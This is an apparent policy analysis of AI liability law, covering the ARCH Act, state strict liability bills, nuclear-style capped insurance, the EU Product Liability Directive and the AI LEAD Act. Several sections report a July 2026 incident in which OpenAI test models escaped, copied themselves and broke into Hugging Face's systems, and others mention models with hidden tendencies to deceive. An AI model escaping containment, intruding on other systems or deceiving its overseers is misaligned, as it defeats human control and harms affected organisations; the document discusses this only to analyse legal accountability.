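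The Act also bars developers from arguing that the AI acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. Strict liability already excludes surprise as an excuse, so the clause matters mainly for causation. When a person freely decides to do harm, courts often treat that decision as breaking the link between the injury and whoever acted earlier. A developer might claim that its model's decision broke the link in the same way. The Act rules out this argument and declares that an AI model is not a legal person and cannot bear responsibility.

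### Causation, thresholds and state borders

Victims would still have to prove that the model caused the harm, which could be the hardest part of the case. The institute's main example is an AI that helps someone develop a bioweapon. If the attacker also had textbooks and a friend with a biology degree, the victims would need evidence that he would have failed without the model. The best evidence would be his conversations with it, which may be on the developer's servers. The institute's complaint that victims can't prove what they can't see therefore applies equally to causation and carelessness. The developer could also argue that the attacker's own decision, rather than the model, caused the harm, because the Act bars that argument only for decisions by an AI.

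The institute's companion bill, Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), offers a partial remedy. It requires developers to keep test results, incident reports and logs of a model's behaviour for at least six years, and a court may draw conclusions against a developer that fails to produce them. The ARCH Act has no such rule and would be stronger with one. The rule would especially help a family relying on the twelve-month count, because they have to show that the model killed 99 other people as well as their relative.

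Because of the thresholds, a developer whose model causes $1,001 million of property damage owes all of it under the Act, while one whose model causes $999 million owes nothing. The companion bill covers smaller harms and also lets victims sue deployers, but they must prove that the model was defective. The ARCH Act's declaration that frontier development is abnormally dangerous has no threshold, and the Act leaves existing claims in place, so a victim of a smaller accident could cite the declaration to support an ordinary lawsuit. The institute's summary calls the activity ultra-hazardous only when it leads to a catastrophe, which suggests that the declaration is broader than the institute intended.

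The Act applies if a resident of the state suffers the harm, if any of the harm happens there, or if the model was merely available there. Most commercial chatbots are available in every state, so if Maine passed the Act, it would on paper govern a disaster in Texas caused by a Californian company. The Constitution probably forbids that, since the Supreme Court held in *Phillips Petroleum v. Shutts* (1985) that a state cannot apply its own law to claims with which it has no significant connection. A Maine family's claim for a death in Maine would be much less open to that objection, wherever the developer had its offices and even if the other 99 deaths happened elsewhere. One state could therefore put pressure on the whole industry, unless Congress overrode its law. A House draft reported in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* would do that for three years.

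### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI would have owed nothing under the Act for the escape of its models. Nobody died or suffered physical injury, so the incident did not meet the first two triggers.

Hugging Face's lawyers could make some argument that its site is critical infrastructure, because many developers depend on it. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) also reports that the models reached more outside organisations than OpenAI had first reported. But the models mainly broke in and copied data, and even losing Hugging Face for a few days would inconvenience programmers but not debilitate a state.

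The property damage also falls far short of the Act's threshold of more than $1 billion. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power, which OpenAI had not then agreed to provide. The demand is not a measure of the damage, but even that amount is less than a tenth of what the Act requires.

OpenAI could also argue that one of the models was a prototype it never meant to release. The Act's declaration refers to "development, training, and release", which could mean that all three are necessary. But the clause that imposes liability has no such condition, so the Act probably covers harm from in-house use.

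Existing law has had more effect so far. More than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident, Axios reported. In September a public interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI under California law, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

Whether the Act could have made OpenAI more careful beforehand depends on how likely the company thought a far worse escape was. If it put the chance of a $10 billion disaster at one in 100,000, its expected liability was $100,000, too little to change much. At one in 1,000, it was $10 million, enough to justify paying for much better isolation. A company that underestimates the danger would learn nothing from a near miss under the Act, because it would pay nothing for one. Under Weil's proposal, the July incident could have led to a large award.

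### Strict liability bills before state legislatures

As of early December 2026, no legislature appears to have introduced the ARCH Act, and critics seem to have ignored it. But legislators in several states have introduced their own strict liability bills, all without a catastrophe threshold.

The New York State Assembly's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), which Assembly member Alex Bores introduced in June, is the closest bill to the ARCH Act. It covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. Like Rhode Island's SB 358, which Weil helped to design, it makes the developer strictly liable when a model does something that would be wrongful if a human did it, unless the user or a company that modified the model intended or could have anticipated the conduct. Only people who were not using the model can sue under the bill. The developer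 is also not liable if the model met the standard the law sets for a human doing the same job. The bill treats a developer much as the law treats an employer, who is liable for an employee's negligence even after hiring and supervising with care.

It is unclear whether this bill would make OpenAI strictly liable for the July incident. Breaking into another company's servers is a crime when a human does it, and Hugging Face was not using the models. But OpenAI was the user as well as the developer, and the earlier warnings suggest that it could have anticipated what happened. If so, strict liability would not apply, and Hugging Face would have only its negligence claim.

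SB 358 covered only large models and died in June 2025, according to BillTrack50's *RI S0358*. Its successor, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), has no size threshold, protects users as well as bystanders, and counts companies that fine-tune a model as developers. Yet it could leave some victims worse off than they are now, because even a good negligence case against a careless developer could fail. The developer has an absolute defence, including against claims under existing law, if the model met the human standard of care or merely performed less well than its user expected without doing anything wrongful.

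New Jersey bill A5607 covers only chatbots. It would require providers to ensure that their chatbots do not injure users, and providers could be liable even if they took all reasonable care (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). The bill follows a template from three advocacy groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which shows that a model bill can find sponsors.

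| Bill | Who is liable | Harm it covers | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act | Frontier developers | Catastrophes only | No known sponsor |
| New York A8833 | Developers of very large models | Injuries to non-users | In committee since its introduction in June 2025 |
| Rhode Island H8052 | Anyone who trains or fine-tunes an AI system | Injuries to anyone | Held for further study in March 2026 |
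| New Jersey A5607 | Chatbot providers | Injuries to users | In committee in November 2026 |

The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2025) raised a common objection to the state's 2025 bill, that developers do not control how others use their models. The objection is stronger against the ARCH Act, which exempts deployers altogether. The institute would reply that deployers cannot inspect or repair the model. Each side is right about some accidents. A hospital cannot find a hidden tendency to deceive in a model it rents, and the developer cannot know that the hospital has connected the model to its ventilators without a backup. Under the ARCH Act, the developer would pay in both cases if enough patients died. The Act would let it seek a contribution only from other developers, so it would need another law to recover anything from the hospital.

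Legislators in other states have proposed different rules. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to liability standards for developers and deployers* (2026) would make victims prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. An Illinois bill uses nearly the same thresholds as the ARCH Act (100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of property damage), but uses them to protect developers from liability. OpenAI supported the bill, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. California legislators introduced two major bills on frontier AI in December 2026 that rely on independent evaluators and limits on computing power, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

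## The nuclear power model: capped liability and compulsory insurance

The ARCH Act would make developers liable for catastrophes without ensuring that they could pay. Congress addressed the same problem for nuclear power in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. Insurers then had no experience of reactor accidents, and utilities would not build reactors without affordable insurance. Price-Anderson makes nuclear plant owners responsible for harm to the public, requires them to insure against it and caps their liability. Cristian Trout, a researcher who now works for an AI insurance company, wants to adapt this arrangement for AI.

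### How Price-Anderson works

The owner's coverage pays for harm to the public even if a supplier or builder caused the accident. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must give up most of its legal defences, including that it took reasonable care. For lesser accidents, liability still depends on ordinary state law.

The owner of each reactor site buys as much liability insurance as the market offers, currently $500 million. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the large reactors in the country share the excess equally. The figures below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, lists the same basic amounts as in force in August 2026.

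| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Site insurance | The insurer of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Industry pool | Owners of 95 reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5% more | $0.75 billion |
| Total | | About $16.3 billion |
| Anything above the total | Congress decides | No set amount |

Suppose an accident does $5 billion of harm. The site's insurer pays the first $500 million, and reactor owners split the remaining $4.5 billion, paying about $47 million per reactor. The owner of the reactor that failed pays the same share per reactor as every other owner. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million a year per reactor for one accident, so collecting the whole pool would take more than six years. The Act does not specify where Congress would get the money for harm above the cap.

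The only serious test so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had evacuated and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. That was well within the site insurance available at the time, and no US accident has ever drawn on the industry pool.

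Other countries follow similar rules under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963. Only the operator is liable, even if no one proves it was at fault, and it must hold insurance or other financial security up to a set amount. Victims generally cannot sue a company that supplied a faulty part, and they normally bring their claims in the country where the accident happened. The revised Paris Convention requires operators to be liable for at least €700 million. A third treaty, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, adds money from its member countries. It would add about $57 million for an accident in the United States, according to the NRC, a tiny amount compared with the US pool.

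Some countries, including Japan, do not cap liability. Japan required Tepco, which owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant, to insure the site for only ¥120 billion, then about $1.5 billion. After three reactors melted down in 2011, the damage to the public exceeded $90 billion. Tepco could not pay this alone, so the Japanese government had to provide money. The Congressional Research Service calculates that US law would cap liability for a similar accident at $47.8 billion, because each reactor would count separately. Tepco's victims therefore had a larger claim than they would have had under US law.

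### Copying the model for AI

In 2024, Trout proposed strict, limited and exclusive liability for "critical AI occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer alone would owe compensation, up to a fixed total, and would have to carry insurance.

Trout changes one important feature of the nuclear system. Nuclear law makes a reactor's operator liable instead of the company that built it, but Trout would make an AI model's developer liable instead of the business that runs it. He argues that developers can usually prevent harm most cheaply, especially when a model acts with little human direction and its developer understands it far better than the customer does.

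The case for a cap starts from the judgment-proof problem. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with $5 billion of assets and a 1% chance of causing a $200 billion catastrophe expects to lose $50 million, while the expected harm is $2 billion. If the law capped liability at $20 billion and required insurance for all of it, a premium that matched the risk would be $200 million a year, four times what the developer would otherwise expect to lose. The cap makes the insurance possible, because no insurer will sell unlimited cover.

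For a company with $300 billion of assets, the same cap has the opposite effect: it cuts the company's exposure under strict liability from the full $2 billion of expected harm to $200 million. To avoid this, Trout would set the cap well above what developers could pay, but he thinks a cap much higher than $200 billion would make companies do less without making them more careful.

Compulsory insurance also addresses overconfidence. The developer that most underestimates the danger may well move fastest and take the lead. It would ignore the remote prospect of a lawsuit, but it would have to pay a yearly premium set by an insurer with a more cautious estimate of the risk.

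### When insurers reduce risk

Insurance can make accidents more likely, because a company has less reason to be careful when someone else pays. Economists call this moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers' inspections, conditions and prices outweigh it.

The evidence from car insurance is mixed. US car insurers fund an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags. In one study, drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer, although they were already safer than average. Another study found strong evidence of moral hazard among insured drivers.

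The effect of insurance on pollution seems to depend on the size of the accident. Insurance against small, frequent leaks has at best reduced pollution slightly and has sometimes increased it, but insurance against oil spills and leaking storage tanks appears to have reduced the harm. An insurer can treat small losses as a cost of business, while the risk of one very large claim gives it a reason to send an inspector.

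An insurer can save money by preventing harm or by helping its client avoid paying for it. Cyber insurers, for example, often refuse to cover a company until it adopts stronger login checks. But according to research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff that Trout cites, they also hire lawyers who help clients hide damaging information. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, which leaves lawyers less to argue about. He adds that under negligence, a single insurer covering a whole industry might even want safety standards to stay low, because courts judge each company against common practice.

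Nuclear power is his best example. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the $500 million policies, employs engineers to inspect plants and adds surcharges to the premiums of riskier ones. Its ratings broadly agree with the regulator's reports. A second insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, is a mutual, owned by its customers. It insures only members of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects and grades plants. After its warnings to one utility were ignored, the institute forced out the chief executive by showing them to the company's board and the regulator.

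However, American Nuclear Insurers was already covering Three Mile Island when the accident happened, and the institute and the mutual came only afterwards. Congress had created the industry pool in 1975, which gave every owner a financial interest in the others' safety, but that interest was evidently too remote to make them act. The threat of tougher government regulation also helped keep the later system working, so insurance was not the only reason it worked.

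Nuclear premiums offer some evidence that insurers can price a disaster that has hardly ever happened. A 1981 study calculated from the premiums that insurers were assuming one serious accident in every 400 years of reactor operation, while a government-commissioned report had estimated one in every 20,000. By 1992, the accident record showed that the insurers had been closer. However, the study appeared two years after the Three Mile Island accident, which may have influenced the premiums.

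Insurers did worse with disasters they had not considered. Before September 11, 2001, most US commercial policies covered terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, and many then withdrew cover or raised prices sharply. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the price of each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. During the Covid-19 pandemic, life insurers coped well because they had planned for epidemics, while insurers that covered business closures took heavy losses because they had not foreseen long lockdowns. Insurers are now aware that AI could cause catastrophes, but they would probably be unprepared for a kind that nobody has imagined.

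### Trout's conclusions about frontier AI

In 2024, Trout's main concern was that developers could not pay for a catastrophe. By late 2025 he thought this mattered less, because companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft could absorb a $20 billion claim, roughly the most that any company can insure. He now puts more weight on the race between developers, the overconfidence of founders, and the fact that safety research helps competitors as much as the company that pays for it. One bad accident could also ruin the whole industry's reputation, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power, but each developer would bear only part of the damage.

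He expects little from a law that makes many AI companies insure against many kinds of harm for about $100 million each. Insurers would compete for customers and learn about the risks only as claims came in. They would also exclude catastrophes if the law let them. The largest developers would buy their policies from captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, so no outsider would check anything.

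Trout would instead require a few frontier developers to insure against named catastrophes for $2 billion or more each, and would ban captive insurers. This is stricter than the nuclear rules, which let a plant owner rely on its own resources if it can prove they are adequate. He hopes the developers would form a mutual. If they refused, the government could force insurers to create a joint pool. In either case, one specialist body would insure all the leading developers and have a reason to pay for safety research that benefits them all.

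Trout works in AI insurance, a business that would benefit from the proposal, although his employer did not fund the research. His evidence supports the narrow design better than the broad one. But the nuclear mutual's success is a single case, and it came in an industry that had just suffered a frightening accident and whose members mostly did not compete with one another. OpenAI and Google, by contrast, would have to open their laboratories to a body partly owned by their rivals.

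### What insurers offer now

Most ordinary business policies were written without AI in mind, so they may cover AI accidents by default. Courts tend to resolve unclear wording in the customer's favour, which gives insurers a reason to add explicit exclusions. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force in August. No state-licensed insurer offered a policy under the usual state controls, known as an admitted product, to replace the lost cover. Even so, Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reported in September that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI. By November the exclusions were spreading through both general liability and professional policies, according to Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*.

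These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI. If a hospital's AI injures a patient and the hospital's policy excludes AI, the patient may have to rely on what the hospital itself can pay. By 2025, insurers including Munich Re, Chubb and the start-ups Armilla and Testudo were offering specialist AI cover, but only for small and medium accidents.

Catastrophes are largely uninsured. Standard policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payout on any one claim. Insurers told Trout in 2025 that a few of them might sell a frontier developer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. He expects little or no cover to be available much above $500 million. A nuclear site with one reactor pays about $1.1 million a year for $500 million of cover,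 or 0.22%, so the AI price is at least 27 times as high for each dollar of cover.

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, is planning a bill that would require developers to carry extensive liability insurance before they release a model. If the bill required billions of dollars of catastrophe cover and no insurer would sell it, the bill would effectively ban releases. If developers could use captives, which are insurers they own themselves, the richest could comply without any outsider examining their models.

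### Subsidies, exemptions and missing data

Critics of Price-Anderson call its cap an unjustified subsidy because nuclear companies never face the full cost of the worst accidents. Supporters reply that victims have a guaranteed source of money and get paid faster than they would through ordinary lawsuits. Both are right. The size of the subsidy depends on how much harm lies above the cap. In the $200 billion example, a $20 billion cap leaves victims or taxpayers with 90% of the loss. That subsidy is hard to justify for Alphabet, but it might be worth accepting for a small developer that could never have paid the rest.

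An industry pool could raise the amount available, but the nuclear pool is large because 95 reactors contribute to it. For five frontier developers to create a pool of $15 billion, each would have to promise $3 billion, which the richest of them could afford. The pool would also give each developer a strong interest in the others' safety, although the nuclear owners' slow response suggests that developers would need to pay something before an accident as well as after it.

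Exclusive liability raises a fairness problem. Under Trout's scheme, a hospital that connected a model to its ventilators without a backup would owe nothing if the result counted as a critical AI occurrence. A second developer that had retrained the model badly would also owe nothing, although the ARCH Act would hold it liable. The main reply is that insurers have limited money to commit, and if ten companies must each insure against the same accident, insurers have to set money aside ten times for one loss. A law could limit the unfairness by letting the developer recover from anyone who caused the harm deliberately or agreed by contract to share the cost, as the nuclear conventions do.

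The comparison with nuclear power is also weaker on causation. A reactor accident happens at a known site with an obvious operator. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, treats nuclear accidents as relatively simple risks for this reason, while AI harm can pass through several companies and countries. Making the developer the only liable party settles who pays once investigators have identified the model, but it does not help victims prove that a model caused the harm.

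Insurers also have almost no record of AI catastrophes on which to base premiums. Trout replies that they can study how accidents might happen, as they do for reactors, and refuse to cover developers that lack particular safeguards. They can also charge more to companies that operate on a larger scale. Such a crude premium would discourage some risky activity, but it would not reward a developer for being more careful than its rivals. Reactors also change slowly enough that an inspector's knowledge stays useful for years, while an AI developer may release several models between annual renewals.

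No insurer could cover the worst harms. Trout suggests that the government could cover losses too large for the market and charge developers according to their risk. He admits that governments are bad at pricing risk. The US flood insurance programme has struggled to set its prices, and payments under Price-Anderson are hardly based on risk. Precautions against a $20 billion accident may also make human extinction less likely, but only if the two have similar causes.

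### The July 2026 incident

Seven months before OpenAI's models escaped, Trout described a very similar event as an example of the accidents he had in mind. In it, a model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

His 2024 proposal would cover the July incident only if it "easily could have" caused a catastrophe, which OpenAI would surely dispute. If the incident qualified, OpenAI would owe Hugging Face compensation regardless of the missed warnings. The sum would be modest because the scheme does not include punitive damages for near misses, as Weil's does.

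The larger effect would come through the insurer. With $2 billion at stake, it would have had good reason to inspect the test environment beforehand and follow up the early warnings. It could have required stronger isolation as a condition of cover. After July it could have raised OpenAI's premium, so the near miss would have cost the company money even though the damage was small. It is much less certain that inspectors would have found the weakness in time, since nuclear insurers had been inspecting plants for years before the Three Mile Island accident.

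Khanna's insurance requirement would take effect when a model is released, so it might not have applied to the unreleased prototype that led the intrusion. OpenAI would presumably have held a policy for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, but whether that policy covered an internal test would depend on its wording.

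## Liability for defective products: the EU directive and the US AI LEAD Act

None of the AI proposals described so far has become law. The enacted law closest to strict liability for AI is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, which replaces a 1985 law. It makes the manufacturer of a defective product pay for the harm the defect causes, even if the manufacturer was careful. As a directive, it sets out what each member state's national law must achieve, and governments have until December 9, 2026 to comply.

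The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) explicitly counts software as a product, which the 1985 law had left unclear. Its explanatory recitals add that this applies whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud, and that the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. OpenAI's argument in California that ChatGPT is a service would therefore fail in the EU.

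### Why this is weaker than the rule for blasting

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts take into account foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users, cybersecurity, and any ability to learn after release. A company that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. Warnings do not make an unsafe product safe, so a chatbot company can't avoid liability by listing everything its model might get wrong.

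Under the directive, a victim has to prove that the product was defective as well as that it caused the harm. By contrast, a passer-by whose arm is broken by rubble from a blast only has to prove that the blast did it. Suppose an AI tool reads scans from 100,000 patients and misses 200 cancers, where experienced radiologists would have missed 500. If a rule like the one for blasting applied, the manufacturer would owe compensation to every patient harmed by one of the 200 mistakes. Under the directive, it could argue that people are entitled to expect no more than a tool that outperforms specialists, and it might owe nothing.

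| | Negligence | EU directive | Abnormally dangerous activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the victim prove carelessness? | Yes | No | No |
| Must the victim prove a defect? | No | Yes, but a court may presume it | No |
| Must the victim prove causation? | Yes | Yes, but a court may presume it | Yes |
| Is it a defence that nobody could have discovered the danger? | Usually | Yes, unless national law excludes it | Generally not |

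People know roughly how safe a kettle or a car's brakes should be, but they have no settled expectation for an AI agent that can write software and spend money, so courts will have to set one in early judgments. The first ruling against a model could also affect far more people than one against a kettle. The directive's recitals allow a court to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective, and every copy of a model version is identical.

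### Which losses count

The directive covers death, personal injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except property used only for work, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work. Only individuals can claim, not companies.

The directive does not cover purely financial losses, breaches of privacy or discrimination. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) cites the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear any losses its AI agent causes them. The directive would not change that, although a company that sells an agent under its own brand would be liable if the agent injured someone.

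The directive removes the old law's exclusion of the first €500 of property damage (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*), so there is no minimum claim. Unlike the nuclear approach, which caps liability and requires insurance, the directive forbids governments to set a cap and does not require insurance. If the manufacturer is insolvent, member states may compensate victims from a separate fund, but they do not have to.

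### Disclosure and presumptions

A victim who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who attends a hearing. It can also require the manufacturer to present technical material in an understandable form.

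The court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once the victim has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the harm if such defects typically cause that kind of harm.

A further presumption may matter most for AI. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, the victim needs to show only that the defect or link is likely. The recitals mention machine learning as an example of such complexity, and the victim does not have to explain how the AI system works. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

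These rules largely address the Future of Life Institute's complaint that the evidence is locked inside the developer's labs. But Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that by June 2026 a business group had asked for official guidance on the presumptions and warned that countries would apply them differently. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland and Sweden have already proposed wording that may make the presumption for complex cases easier to use. The firm also warns that many member states do not protect communications with a company's in-house lawyers from disclosure. A developer might respond by putting less in writing about its model's dangers, which is close to Ramakrishnan's objection to strict liability.

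### Defences and open-source software

A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, or that the defect arose because the product complied with a legal requirement. Normally, it is also not liable if it shows that the defect probably arose after release, but this defence does not cover defects caused by software, updates or missing security updates within its control. A developer that still runs and updates its model could rarely use this defence.

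The "development risk" defence matters more for frontier AI. It frees a manufacturer from liability if the manufacturer proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under its control. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence, while Germany will keep it for almost everything except genetic engineering products.

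It is unclear how much the defence would help an AI developer. Developers know that their models sometimes behave in ways nobody predicted, so a developer could hardly claim that the general danger was undiscoverable. But it might claim that a particular failure was, such as a hidden tendency to deceive that no existing test could detect. A court would then have to reconcile the defence with the recital that keeps manufacturers liable for unexpected behaviour.

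Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a small model isn't liable for its defects, but a company that builds the model into a product it sells is. Software supplied for a price, or in exchange for personal data used for purposes such as advertising, is not exempt. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a large company that gives away a model's weights to attract customers to its paid services. Its motive is commercial, but according to the recitals, merely putting free software in an open repository doesn't place it on the market. Some open-weight models also come with licences that restrict their use, while the exemption is meant for software that anyone may freely use, change and share. The ARCH Act is much stricter, since it makes frontier developers liable for five years after they publish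 a model's weights.

### An example, from claim to judgment

In July 2026 a Florida pastor sued OpenAI in a California court. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, he alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous medical advice and that he delayed getting care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs.

Suppose something similar happens in Hungary in 2027 to a woman using a new symptom-checking app that a small company built on a frontier developer's model. She reports a swollen calf and shortness of breath, and the app tells her to rest for a few days. She has a blood clot, which costs her €40,000 in lost earnings and care. She can sue the app company as the manufacturer, the frontier developer as the manufacturer of a defective component, or both. If both are liable, she can demand the whole sum from either.

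The companies might answer that her complaint is about information, which the directive does not count as a product. The EU's highest court held in *Krone* (2021) that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The woman would reply that the app is software whose purpose is to assess symptoms. She has the better argument, but the question would be harder to decide if a general-purpose chatbot had given the same advice.

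Her chat log and hospital records make the claim plausible, so the court orders the companies to disclose their test results. Suppose these show that the model missed 8 of 100 clots in patients with her symptoms, while a simple checklist that doctors use would have missed 2. That is good evidence of a defect. If the companies had refused to disclose the results, the court would have presumed a defect.

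Delayed treatment is a typical result of missing an emergency, so the court also presumes causation. The companies could rebut that presumption with scans showing that the clot had caused the damage before she opened the app. They could not use the development risk defence, because their own tests had revealed the problem. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not protect them either.

Her own conduct could reduce the award. If the app had also displayed a message telling her to call an ambulance, and the court found her a quarter responsible for ignoring it, she would receive €30,000, plus whatever Hungarian law allows for pain and suffering. The app company could try to recover some of the money from the frontier developer. If she had instead lost €40,000 by following bad investment advice from the app, she would have no claim under the directive.

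### Countries that are not ready

The example is set in Hungary because it was the first country to pass the law the directive requires, in December 2025. Reed Smith found in late summer 2026 that only Croatia and Lithuania had also done so. Another twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

Germany has since passed its law, according to an October press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The new rules will cover apps, other software and AI from December 9, Nicolas reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). Januschewsky found that Austria's government had consulted on a draft by November 12 but had not put a bill before parliament by December 4.

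If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there cannot sue a company directly under the directive. The country's courts must interpret existing law to fit the directive as far as they can, and the injured person may be able to claim compensation from the government for its delay.

Even in countries that are ready, the new rules apply only to products first supplied after December 8, 2026. A chatbot already on sale remains under the 1985 law, but a substantial update could bring it under the new rules, because under the recitals a substantially modified product counts as a new one. Developers update their models often, so existing products may soon be covered.

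### The AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed the revised Product Liability Directive and the AI Liability Directive together in September 2022. The AI Liability Directive was for victims suing over someone's fault, and the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) describes it as a set of rules on disclosure and the burden of proof. It would have applied to companies as well as people, and to any loss that national law compensates, including discrimination.

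The proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and it would have made it easier for victims to prove causation. Suppose a bank carelessly skips a required check on its lending model, and the model wrongly refuses a loan. The applicant can prove the carelessness and the refusal but not that one caused the other, because nobody can trace how the model reached its decision. If the link was reasonably likely, the court could have presumed it, and the bank would have had to disprove it.

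The Commission planned only to review the need for strict liability five years after the AI Liability Directive took effect. The European Parliament had already called in 2020 for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, with compensation of up to €2 million for death or injury. The Future of Life Institute campaigned for the directive to impose strict liability on general-purpose AI. A 2024 study for the Parliament's research service recommended extending the proposal to general-purpose models and discussed combining fault-based and strict liability.

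In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it expected no agreement. Industry groups had opposed it, and Kosma Złotowski, who was drafting the opinion of the Parliament's consumer protection committee, had called it premature and unnecessary. Opponents argued that it was enough to have the Product Liability Directive and the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI before harm occurs. Axel Voss, the German conservative in charge of the proposal in the Parliament, accused the Commission of giving in to big technology companies.

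The opponents had a reasonable point about physical injuries, since the Product Liability Directive already makes those easier to prove. But it doesn't help someone refused a loan, or a company whose systems an AI agent has damaged. In an October 2026 interview with Jahangir in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Brando Benifei, a centre-left Italian member of the Parliament, discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal and the difficulty of dividing responsibility among companies.

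Lawmakers are now divided over whether to revive the rules. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes one Green member as saying, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." Existing European law easily covers an exploding charger, but it is less settled on cases where an AI system harms someone without obviously malfunctioning.

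### The AI LEAD Act and the American courts

On September 29, 2025, US Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act*, which would create a federal product liability law for AI. The sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, defines an AI system broadly enough to include software that only makes recommendations, with no threshold for computing power.

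PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* lists four ways a claimant could win: by showing that the developer designed the system without reasonable care, gave inadequate instructions or warnings, broke an express promise about the product, or sold a product that was defective and unreasonably dangerous. The design claim is essentially negligence. Only the last is strict liability in the usual American sense, and like the EU directive it requires a defect.

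Companies that deploy an AI system would be liable if they substantially modified or deliberately misused it, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*. The bill would override state law only where the two conflict, as Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains, so it would leave more room for state bills than the House draft mentioned earlier. Its most contentious feature may be that it would apply to lawsuits filed after it became law even if the harm had happened before. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* says this could raise questions of due process and fairness.

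According to PolicySoup, the bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and is still there. Unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

Until Congress acts, the courts have to decide whether a chatbot is a product. The most important ruling so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to invented characters. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed product liability claims based on defects in the app, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not claims based on the ideas it expressed.

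That distinction resembles Europe's exclusion of information, and it may be hard to maintain for a chatbot. A model's words depend on how its developer designed and trained it, so a plaintiff's lawyer can often describe a harmful answer as a design defect. The developer's lawyer can just as easily respond that the claim is an objection to speech.

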